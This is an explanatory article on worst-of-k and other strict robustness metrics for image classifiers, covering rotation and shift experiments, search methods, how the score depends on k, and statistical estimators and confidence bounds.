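# Worst-of-k and Other Strict Robustness Metrics for Image Classifiers

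## Scoring a classifier on altered copies of an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its clean accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly in a test set, usually a few thousand labelled pictures from outside its training data. In use, however, pictures may be tilted, blurred or compressed, and a classifier that recognises a truck in one photograph may miss it when the photograph is rotated by ten degrees. Researchers therefore also test classifiers on altered copies of each picture and combine the results into one number. The lenient method averages accuracy over all the copies. The strict method counts a picture as correct only if the classifier labels every copy correctly, so its score can be much lower. When k copies of each picture are drawn at random, the strict score is called worst-of-k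 accuracy.

### Perturbations, and how often each one occurs

A perturbation is a change to an image, such as a small rotation, shift or added noise, that should not change its correct label. Each altered copy is a variant, and the perturbation set is all the changes a test allows. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their exhaustive test used every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 variants of each image. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of damage, such as fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 variants of each test photograph. In *Adversarial Robustness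 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) let every pixel value change independently by up to 8/255 of its range, which allows far too many variants to list.

The set of allowed variants doesn't specify how likely each one is, so a test also needs a probability distribution from which to draw them. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) bases its framework on this distribution. Each image has a failure probability p, the chance that the classifier gets a randomly drawn variant wrong, and the mean of p over all images is the error rate under random perturbation. Suppose a classifier fails on one photo only when the rotation exceeds 25 degrees either way. If all angles from −30 to 30 degrees are equally likely, p is 1/6. If most draws fall near zero, p is much smaller, even though the set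 still contains the same variants that the classifier gets wrong.

Hendrycks and Dietterich want the distribution to approximate how often each change occurs in the real world. Wang and colleagues think a close match is usually infeasible, and would choose a distribution that reflects the kinds of change the classifier should withstand. The simplest choice, which the formulas below use, is to weight every variant on a fixed list equally.

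### One table, four summaries

The results for any perturbation set fit into a table with n rows, one per image, and m columns, one per variant. The entry in row i and column j, s(i, j), is 1 if the classifier is right on variant j of image i and 0 if it is wrong.

The average of all cells, (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j), is average-case accuracy.

The accuracy of the worst column, minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ s(i, j), is the accuracy under the single perturbation that does most harm across the whole test set. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports a measure of this kind for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and act as classifiers when the questions are multiple choice. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on clean images from a general test called MMBench and lost 26.3 percentage points in its worst column, which leaves 62.1%. Its average loss over all 133 columns works out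 at about 1.9 points. A few very damaging alterations barely change an average over so many columns, which is why Saxena and colleagues prefer to report the drops.

The share of rows with no error is (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ s(i, j). If the columns cover the entire perturbation set, this is worst-case accuracy. The formula for the worst column takes the minimum and the average in the opposite order. Papers are not consistent about this order, so a reader has to check the formula to know which number "worst case" refers to. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe adversarial robustness, meaning robustness against deliberately chosen perturbations, with the minimum on the outside, which read literally means that the same perturbation is used for every image. The "Worst-Case Drop" in *VLM-RobustBench* is also a column measure. Wang and colleagues put the worst case inside the average, so each image gets its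 own worst perturbation.

The fourth summary is the share of rows in which the classifier gives the original and all its variants the same label, right or wrong. To compute it, the tester has to keep the predicted labels as well as the ones and zeros, since two wrong answers can differ.

The worst column also requires each column to be the same alteration in every row. If the tester draws new random rotations for each image, column three is just the third draw, and its accuracy differs from column four's only by chance. The row summaries do not have this requirement.

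### Why the strict score is never the higher one

The three summaries of right and wrong always fall in the same order:

share of error-free rows ≤ accuracy of the worst column ≤ average of all cells.

The first inequality holds because an error-free row has a 1 in every column, so every column's accuracy, including the worst, is at least the share of error-free rows. The second holds because the average of all cells is the mean of the column accuracies, and a mean cannot be less than the smallest of the values averaged.

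Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove the first inequality for perturbation sets of any size. An opponent who may pick a different perturbation for each image can also pick the same one every time, so they do at least as much damage as an opponent who must use one perturbation for all images. The other end of their chain is clean accuracy, which cannot be lower than accuracy on the worst column if "no change" counts as one of the perturbations. Clean accuracy can be higher or lower than the average over variants. On MMMU-Pro, a test of professional-level questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher on the altered images than on the clean ones.

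The strict score, which is the share of images classified correctly in every variant, can be far below the average accuracy. Each error affects only one image, so if the average accuracy is a with m variants per image, at most a share m(1 − a) of the images can have an error. With 100 variants per image and an average accuracy of 99%, the strict score can be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

A table of five photos and five variants is enough to show both extremes. Ticks mark right answers and crosses mark wrong ones.

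| | Model A, variants 1 to 5 | Model B, variants 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Photo 2 | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Photo 3 | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Photo 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Photo 5 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ |

Each model gets 20 of 25 cells right, so both average 80%. Each model also has one error in every column, so its accuracy on the worst column is 80% too. Their worst-of-k accuracy differs because model A has no error-free rows and scores 0%, while model B has four out of five and scores 80%.

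Which model is better depends on how the system uses its predictions. If a single wrong answer among five views does the damage, B is safe on four photos and A on none. If the system can take a majority vote over several variants, as Engstrom and colleagues tried, A gets all five photos right and B still gets four. Wang and colleagues object to strict scores more generally. They imagine a classifier for medical scans that withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the rest. A strict count would favour it over one that gets 95% of noisy scans right overall but is completely safe on far fewer, yet they would rather have the second. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) similarly points out that a single image counts as "not robust" whether its prediction survives 99% of small changes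 or 1%.

### Being right and being consistent

Suppose model B gives photo 5 the same wrong label on the original and all five variants. Its prediction then never changes between versions of the same photo, so it is 100% consistent and 80% accurate. A program that answers "cat" to everything is also 100% consistent, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. A consistency score counts a photo whether the model always labels it correctly or always gives it the same wrong label.

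Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the competing definitions by what the tester compares the prediction on a variant with. Comparing it with the prediction on the original measures consistency. Comparing it with the original's true label gives the ones and zeros in the table above. Ideally, the tester would compare it with the variant's own true label. All three comparisons give the same result if the classifier is right on the original and the perturbation doesn't change the true label, but they can differ if either condition fails.

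The change in accuracy can understate how many predictions a perturbation changes, because gains and losses cancel. Let r be the share of images whose predictions go from right to wrong under the perturbation, u the share that go from wrong to right, and q the share that go from one wrong label to another. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy changes by u − r, while the share of changed predictions is r + u + q.

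In their own experiment, they tested programs that recognise an image from the weights of a small neural network encoding it, and altered the weights in ways that leave the encoded image the same. On 10,000 images, one such alteration changed 7.3% of a program's predictions but barely affected its accuracy. A stronger one changed 22.0% and lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for ordinary pictures. Shifting images sideways or up and down changed a vision-language model's answers from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times, a net loss of only 76 correct answers.

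Accuracy does not change when a prediction moves from one wrong label to another. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on three photos and six copies with altered brightness. Accuracy was one in three before and after the alteration. Five of the six predictions stayed the same, so the sixth must have moved from one wrong label to another. The paper sets separate requirements for correctness and consistency, and ResNet50 meets the first but not the second in this example. Consistency can also be measured on unlabelled images.

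### The borrowed label

Variants rarely come with their own true labels, as Wang and colleagues note, so the tester reuses the original image's label. This is safe only if every perturbation in the set preserves the label. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) defines a set of changes as label-preserving if the true answer for the original remains correct for every changed version. Slight changes in brightness and small rotations normally preserve the label, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down changes it to a 9.

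Every metric that scores variants against the original's label depends on the variants keeping that label, but strict metrics are affected much more when one doesn't. Suppose one of a photo's five variants no longer matches the label. A flawless classifier names what the altered picture now shows, so it gets a cross for that variant. Its average for the row falls to 80%, while under the strict metric the whole row counts as a failure. If every photo has one such variant, the flawless classifier produces the same table as model A, and the two can't be told apart from the ticks and crosses.

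The error can also make a model look better than it is. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits. It was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits however their pixels were changed, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. On the rest, it usually kept the original label, which counts as a success under the guarantee.

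No simple limit on the size of a change solves the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always ranks same-label images as closer than different-label ones would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Engstrom and colleagues make a similar point less formally, saying that a precise definition of "visually similar" would have to capture human perception.

Testers can ask people to label altered images to find out how much alteration is acceptable. Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 participants original and altered pictures for a fifth of a second each, asked whether there was a car, and looked for the amount of visible change at which human performance dropped significantly. On a scale from 0 (no visible loss) towards 1, people stayed as accurate as before up to 0.84 for artificial frost but only up to 0.48 for random colour changes. These limits are a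 far better guide than a guess, but they come from groups of images. A range in which people do as well as before overall can still contain single variants that nobody could label. One such variant has little effect on an average, but it makes the whole image count as a failure under a strict metric.

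## Worst-of-k: definition and the rotation and translation experiments

Engstrom and colleagues defined worst-of-k in their study of rotations and shifts, which they released in 2017 and published in 2019. Three numbers describe each of their perturbations: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. To score one image, the tester:

1. draws k settings of the three numbers at random from the allowed range;
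2. makes the k variants and runs the classifier on each;
3. keeps the variant on which the classifier does worst;
4. counts the image as correct only if the classifier labels that variant correctly.

Worst-of-k needs a rule for deciding which variant of an image is worst, because a classifier gives every label a probability before it settles on an answer. Researchers usually measure how badly a classifier does by the loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. But a right answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose a classifier rates one variant of a truck photo 40% truck, 30% car and 30% bus, and another variant 45% truck and 55% car. It gets the first variant right with a loss of 0.92 and the second wrong with a loss of 0.80. A tester who kept only the variant with the highest loss would count this photo as correctly classified. The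 strict score therefore has to count any wrong answer as worse than any right one.

When k is 1, the score equals average-case accuracy, apart from random sampling error. Each further draw can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, so the score can only fall or stay the same as k grows. How fast it falls depends on the failure probability of each image. Grid search, the extreme case, tries every setting on a fixed list and fails the image if any of them produces a wrong answer. The grid result is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a classifier can also fail at an angle between two grid points, though Engstrom and colleagues treat it as the true worst case.

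Both methods need only the classifier's outputs, and they choose the worst variant separately for each image, unlike some later tests with similar names. For example, the "worst-of-N" shift test in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) picks one shift for a whole batch of images, so its score depends on the batch size.

### Three datasets, four scores

Engstrom and colleagues tested standard classifiers on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures in ten classes, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On all three, they rotated images by up to 30 degrees and used a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift. They shifted images by up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 24 pixels on ImageNet.

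The table gives accuracy in percent, with the drop from clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Standard model for | Clean | Random variants | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 (12.57) | 47.83 (28.13) | 31.42 (44.54) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 60.93 (31.69) | 20.13 (72.49) | 2.80 (89.82) |
| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 (5.08) | 73.32 (25.99) | 26.02 (73.29) |

The CIFAR-10 classifier gets about six in ten random variants right, yet nearly every picture has some small rotation and shift that makes it fail. The datasets also rank differently under the two metrics. MNIST has by far the smallest drop in accuracy on random variants, 5 points against ImageNet's 13, but on the grid it loses 73 points against ImageNet's 45. At k = 10, ImageNet still has the slightly larger drop, so ten draws are too few to show the reversal.

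Ten draws can lower accuracy so much because many images fail on a sizeable share of the settings. On MNIST, about 10% of the digits that the classifier gets right when unaltered fail on at least a fifth of the grid. If a digit fails on exactly a fifth of the settings, ten random draws have roughly an 89% chance of including a failure, compared with about 1% if it fails on only one of the 775. Most images fail on few settings, and these images account for much of the gap between the last two columns.

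Combining rotations and shifts also lowers MNIST accuracy much more than either does alone. The classifier has 70.98% accuracy on the grid with rotations alone and 89.80% with shifts alone, so at most 39% of the digits fail on one or the other. With both together, 74% fail. More than a third of the digits are therefore classified correctly under every rotation and every shift tested separately, and fail only under a combination. On ImageNet, by contrast, the drops from rotations alone (31 points) and shifts alone (16 points) add up to slightly more than the combined drop.

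*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) used the same 775 settings and checked some of its models against 7,500, which lowered accuracy only slightly further. An earlier workshop paper on MNIST, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues, used 4,900 settings, combining one-pixel shifts with 100 angles, and found an accuracy of 0.01%. That is far below the 26.02% in the table, but the two results come from different models, so the finer grid may explain little of the difference. Models with almost the same clean accuracy can differ a lot on the strict score. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier of Yang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.11%, half a point below the one in the table, but scored 9.52% on the 775-setting grid, compared with 2.80%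 for the one in the table.

### Is cropping to blame?

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves empty corners or edges, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. The classifier may therefore fail because the part it needs has been cut off. To test this, they put a black border around each image before altering it, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new models on the bordered images.

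Accuracy still dropped sharply with the border added. Grid accuracy was 6.55% on CIFAR-10, about four points higher than without the border, and 15.38% on ImageNet, half the figure without it. Worst-of-10 accuracy was 25.51% on CIFAR-10 and 29.51% on ImageNet. Lost image content therefore can't be the main reason for the drops.

However, the score does depend on what fills the empty space. A further experiment on CIFAR-10 filled it by mirroring the picture at its edges instead of using black. One model, trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black filling, scored 91.09% on random variants with black filling and 87.67% with mirrored filling. Its grid accuracy fell from 59.87% to 40.55%. The change in filling lowered accuracy by about three points under the lenient metric and about 19 under the strict one, so two grid scores are hard to compare unless both tests fill the gaps in the same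 way.

### How the metric changes the verdict on data augmentation

The obvious remedy for a classifier that fails on rotated pictures is to train it on rotated pictures. Data augmentation does this by applying a random perturbation to each training image. Engstrom and colleagues used the same range of rotations and shifts in training and testing. The table compares four of their ImageNet models, including one trained without the standard random cropping and one trained on the worst of ten variants, a method described below.

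| ImageNet model | Clean | Random variants | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 70.81 | 59.09 | 16.52 |
| Standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| Augmented with rotations and shifts | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

The augmented model scores 68.60% on random variants, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 65.96%, so random variants no longer reduce its accuracy. On the grid it scores 32.90%, against 31.42% for the standard model. Its lead over the standard model shrinks as the test gets stricter, from 5.2 points on random variants to 2.8 on the worst of ten (50.62% against 47.83%) and 1.5 on the grid. Augmentation has reduced the share of settings that cause errors, but about as many photos as before still have at least one such setting. Someone who needs a classifier to be right on every view of an object would therefore gain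 almost nothing from augmentation, and would lose ten points of clean accuracy.

Random cropping shows the opposite pattern. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by about four points on random variants and 15 on the grid, so a tester who looked only at the average would underestimate how much it helps.

On the two smaller datasets, augmentation helps under either metric. It raises grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.02% to 95.79% on MNIST. Even after augmentation, the measured vulnerability depends on the metric. The augmented CIFAR-10 model classifies 90.92% of random variants correctly, about a point above its clean accuracy of 90.02%, but its grid accuracy is 31 points below its clean accuracy.

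The choice of metric can change which of two models ranks higher. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained against small changes in pixel values. The standard classifier is more accurate on random variants (60.93% to 58.33%) and on the worst of ten (20.13% to 19.38%), but less accurate on the grid (2.80% to 6.02%), where both models do very poorly. Resistance to pixel noise evidently does not carry over to rotations and shifts. On MNIST, the pixel-trained classifier has a clean accuracy of 98.65% but a grid accuracy of only 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the standard model.

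### Why gradient search did worse than ten random tries

Trying 775 settings per image is slow. Researchers who work on pixel noise have a faster method that reliably finds damaging perturbations of that kind. The tester calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each input number, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss most, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues applied this method to the angle and the two shifts, starting from a random setting.

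| Standard model for | Random variants | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| MNIST | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |

Ten random draws lowered accuracy more than the gradient method did on all three datasets, although only the gradient method needs full access to the model. On ImageNet the gradient method was no more effective than a single random draw, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly less effective. The augmented ImageNet model scored 66.05% under gradient search, slightly above its clean accuracy. A tester who relied on this method alone would have concluded that rotations and translations don't harm the model, but under grid search it misclassifies two thirds of the photos.

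To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images against angle and shift, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that always goes uphill stops at the nearest peak, even if the classifier still gives the right answer there. MNIST has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered, so it may misclassify a photo at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then fail again. None of this affects random draws, because they don't depend on what lies between one setting and the next.

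*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a more efficient search tool called GeoRobust. It divides the range of settings into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could still contain the worst setting, including large ones it has barely explored. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared it with random draws and grid search on an ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy of 74%. For rotations alone, all three methods lowered accuracy to 58%. With rotation, shift and scaling combined, GeoRobust lowered it to 46% after about 1,300 tries per image. Grid search needed 100,000 tries to reach 46%, and 8,000 random draws lowered accuracy to 49%.

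With rotations and shifts but no scaling, accuracy was 46% under GeoRobust, 49% under the grid and 51% under random draws. GeoRobust found failures that the grid missed, so the grid's score overstates worst-case accuracy. Random sampling came within five points of GeoRobust in every combination of transformations tested, which is respectable for a method that doesn't use earlier draws to choose later ones.

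Wang, Xu and colleagues then ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, with rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. Two of them, ResNet101 and Swin, had clean accuracies of 80.0% and 80.2%. On the worst variants the search found, accuracy fell to 54.2% for ResNet101 and 34.6% for Swin.

Gradient search has the same weakness outside classification. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tests a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. A network finds the corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The system fails on an image if some allowed perturbation puts the estimate more than a kilometre out. On 100 images with rotation as the only perturbation, gradient search did no better than random sampling. When the contrast could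 vary too, gradient search did worse than random sampling. GeoRobust found the most failures in both tests.

With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, gradient search stalled at a median error of about 500 metres, while GeoRobust passed a kilometre within two seconds per image. For gradient search, Theau and Ducoffe had to replace the usual position calculation with one that has usable gradients. The substitute is unlikely to explain the difference, because its median error on 1,000 images was 238 metres, close to the original's 201. It did, however, produce some very large errors.

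### Training on the worst of ten

Worst-of-k can also serve as a form of adversarial training. Each time a training image comes up, Engstrom and colleagues draw ten random variants, run the model on all of them, and train only on the one with the highest loss. A full grid search at every step would multiply the training time by roughly the number of settings. Drawing ten variants multiplies it by only about six, because the nine extra variants need only a prediction, not the second pass that updates the network.

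On ImageNet, the method raised grid accuracy to 52.76%, 20 points higher than ordinary augmentation, and kept clean accuracy at the standard model's level. On CIFAR-10, it raised grid accuracy from 58.90% to 69.17%. Average accuracy on random variants was already so high that it had little room to improve, and it rose only from 90.92% to 92.35%.

Yang and colleagues also tried 20 draws per image, which brought only a small gain and took roughly three times the training time. Adding a penalty for differences in how the model treats a variant and the original helped more. With ten draws, the penalty raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy from 71.17% to 77.47% and lowered clean accuracy by just over a point. Even a single random draw per image gave 73.50% with the penalty, more than ten draws gave without it.

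Gradient search was a weak test in their experiments too, but it worked at least as well as worst-of-k for choosing training examples. Their best CIFAR-10 result in the main comparison, 78.93%, came from a model trained with gradient search. Training examples can be useful without being the worst possible ones, but in a test, every failure the search misses inflates the score.

Some networks are designed to tolerate rotations or shifts. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers mostly tested such networks on random transformations. On the grid, one of these networks, G-ResNet44, scored 16.85% on CIFAR-10 after standard training and 71.64% after training that included random rotations.

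### Voting over random variants

In Engstrom and colleagues' majority vote, the model labels several random variants of each input image, shifted by up to 5% of the image size and rotated by up to 15 degrees, and returns the most common label. This needs no retraining, but the time per image grows with the number of variants.

Voting worked best on models trained on rotated and shifted images. It raised the grid accuracy of the augmented ImageNet model from 32.90% to 44.46% and its clean accuracy from 65.96% to 72.44%. Voting combined with worst-of-10 training gave grid accuracies of 56% on ImageNet, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST, compared with 31%, 3% and 26% for the standard models.

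For models without such training, the results were mixed. The standard ImageNet model gained nine points of grid accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 model gained five but lost twelve points of clean accuracy. On MNIST, voting lowered grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%. One difficulty is that voting adds its own rotations to any already applied to the image, so a digit tilted by 30 degrees may reach the classifier tilted by 45.

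## How the score depends on k

How far worst-of-k accuracy falls as k grows depends on whether the failures fall on a few images or on many.

### The average of (1 − p)^k

Take an image with failure probability p. The classifier gets one random variant right with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws the variants independently, it gets two right with probability (1 − p)², and all k with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected worst-of-k accuracy is the average of this over the test set:

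W(k) = average over images of (1 − p)^k.

At k = 1, the score is average-case accuracy. As k grows, the score falls towards the share of images with p = 0, because these images always contribute 1 while the contribution of every other image shrinks towards zero. If the perturbation set is a finite list, that limit is worst-case accuracy. If the settings vary continuously, the limit can be higher, because a classifier may fail only at isolated settings that a random draw practically never selects.

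Average accuracy, a, puts limits on the strict score:

a^k ≤ W(k) ≤ a.

The score equals the upper limit, average accuracy, when the classifier gets each image either always right or always wrong, because more draws then change nothing. The lower limit, average accuracy to the power k, follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of an upward-curving function such as x^k is at least the function's value at the average. For example, if the classifier gets one image right on all variants and another on half of them, average accuracy is 75%. Worst-of-2 accuracy is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%, which is more than 0.75² = 56.25%. The score equals the lower limit only if the classifier has the same accuracy on every image.

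A test set with three kinds of image shows how the score falls:

| Share of images | p | Right on 1 draw | Right on all 10 | Right on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.02 | 98% | 81.7% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Whole set | | 89.4% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Almost all the images with p = 0.5 fail at least once in the first ten draws. An image with p = 0.02 takes about 34 draws to become more likely than not to have failed. Images with p = 0.02 lower average accuracy by only 0.6 points, but they account for most of the fall in the score from k = 10 to k = 100. As k increases further, the score approaches 50%. If all the images had the same p and average accuracy were still 89.4%, the score would be 33% at k = 10 and practically zero at k = 100.

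Real test sets have many values of p, and the smallest ones determine how the score behaves at large k. Researchers have worked out this behavior for language models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is now the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the share the model never solves is again the average of (1 − p)^k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), this average shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) for large k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that such a power law requires a distribution of this shape near zero.

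For image classifiers, the same result describes how far the score is above its limit. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and worst-of-k accuracy is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 50% for one draw, 9.1% for ten and 1.0% for a hundred. If α were 1/2, a tester would need a hundred times as many draws to bring the score ten times closer to its limit. A curve that looks almost flat between 10 and 20 draws may therefore still be well above its limit.

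### Testing whether all images are equally fragile

If every image had the same failure probability, the worst-of-10 score would equal the lower limit, a^10, where a is the average accuracy. The table compares that prediction with the scores Engstrom and colleagues reported, in percent.

| Model | Random variants | Worst of 10 if all images had the same p | Worst of 10, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
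| ImageNet, standard | 63.39 | 1.0 | 47.83 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 68.60 | 2.3 | 50.62 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.93 | 0.7 | 20.13 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.92 | 38.6 | 79.92 |
| MNIST, standard | 94.23 | 55.2 | 73.32 |

In every row the reported score is well above the prediction, so the failures are concentrated in some images. The standard ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models have nearly the same average accuracy, but the ImageNet score at k = 10 is more than twice as high. The ImageNet model's errors are concentrated more in photos that it gets wrong most of the time.

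Some concentration is unsurprising, because the ImageNet classifier gets 24% of the unaltered photos wrong. Suppose it also got every variant of those photos wrong, and all the other photos had the same p. The worst-of-10 score would then be about 12%, far below the reported 47.83%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 1.4%, compared with a reported 20.13%. Even among photos that the classifier recognises when they are unaltered, its failure rate on the variants must therefore vary widely from photo to photo.

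A second check compares two values of k for the same model. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) trained MNIST classifiers on the worst of ten variants and tested them with rotations, shifts, shearing (slanting the digit) and changes of scale. Accuracy was 75.91% at worst-of-10 and 39.58% at worst-of-100. If every digit had the same p, the second score would be the first to the tenth power, or 6.4%. The measured score was much higher, so the digits differed greatly in how often they failed, even after training against such perturbations.

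### What k correct answers prove about one image

An image that passes all k draws may still have a p above zero. Setting its chance of passing, (1 − p)^k, equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For k = 10, the bound on p is 26%, because if p were any higher, ten correct answers in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. For k = 100 the bound is 3%, and for large k it is roughly 3/k.

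This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a probability from a count. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) gives the general one-sided form, which also covers images with some failures. For one failure in ten draws, the upper bound on the failure probability is 39%.

The 95% applies to each image separately. Across 10,000 images, some bounds will probably be wrong. If a tester wants all of them to hold at once, the usual remedy is to divide the 5% risk of error among the images, which the same paper does for its own bounds across a whole test set. Each image then gets a risk of 0.0005%, and the bounds become much weaker:

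| Draws, all correct | Bound on p for one image | Bound on p for 10,000 images at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 71% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% |

These bounds allow for the least favourable case. The typical image that passes has a much lower p, because images with a high p mostly fail. In the three-group example, the average p among images that pass ten draws is 0.7%. In general, the average p among images that pass k draws is 1 − W(k + 1)/W(k), which is the chance that a randomly chosen one of them fails on the next draw.

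Ten draws also give a poor estimate of p. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 random samples per image to get stable estimates of how often a prediction stays the same. Researchers who certify robustness by proving a guarantee for each image use similar numbers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses 10,000 draws per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 100,000 on MNIST, and allows a 0.1% risk of error for each bound.

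Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million draws without a failure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, describes an alternative for such rare failures called adaptive multi-level splitting. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps, and a tester can estimate the probability of each step with far fewer samples.

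### Estimating worst-of-k from more than k draws

A tester who draws exactly ten variants of an image learns only whether it passed or failed. With more draws, the same test gives a steadier estimate. Suppose the tester makes n draws, where n is at least k, and the classifier gets c of them right. The estimate of (1 − p)^k for that image is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k draws that contain no failure. Every such group is itself a fair worst-of-k test, so the estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions its average is exactly (1 − p)^k. Averaging it over images gives an unbiased estimate of W(k).

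The formula comes from tests of language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with 200 attempts at each programming problem and k up to 100. This is one minus the chance that all k attempts fail, so that version of the formula counts failures instead of successes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) defined pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is worst-of-k accuracy with repeated attempts in place of image variants. On its retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts and in all of eight attempts about 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, it would have succeeded in all eight only about 2% of the time, so its failures were also concentrated in certain tasks.

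Raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k gives too high a score on average, again because of Jensen's inequality. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, gives both this simple formula and the unbiased one. With 20 draws and a true p of 0.1, the correct score for k = 10 is 34.9%, but the simple method gives 43.2% on average. For a single image with 19 correct draws out of 20, the unbiased estimate is 50% and the simple one is 60%. For pass@k, the simple method gives too low a score on average, and Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

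Chen and colleagues also warn that computing the two binomial coefficients separately produces enormous numbers. Multiplying the k fractions c/n, (c − 1)/(n − 1), …, (c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1) avoids this problem. One set of n draws gives an unbiased estimate of the score for every k up to n, but not for any larger k.

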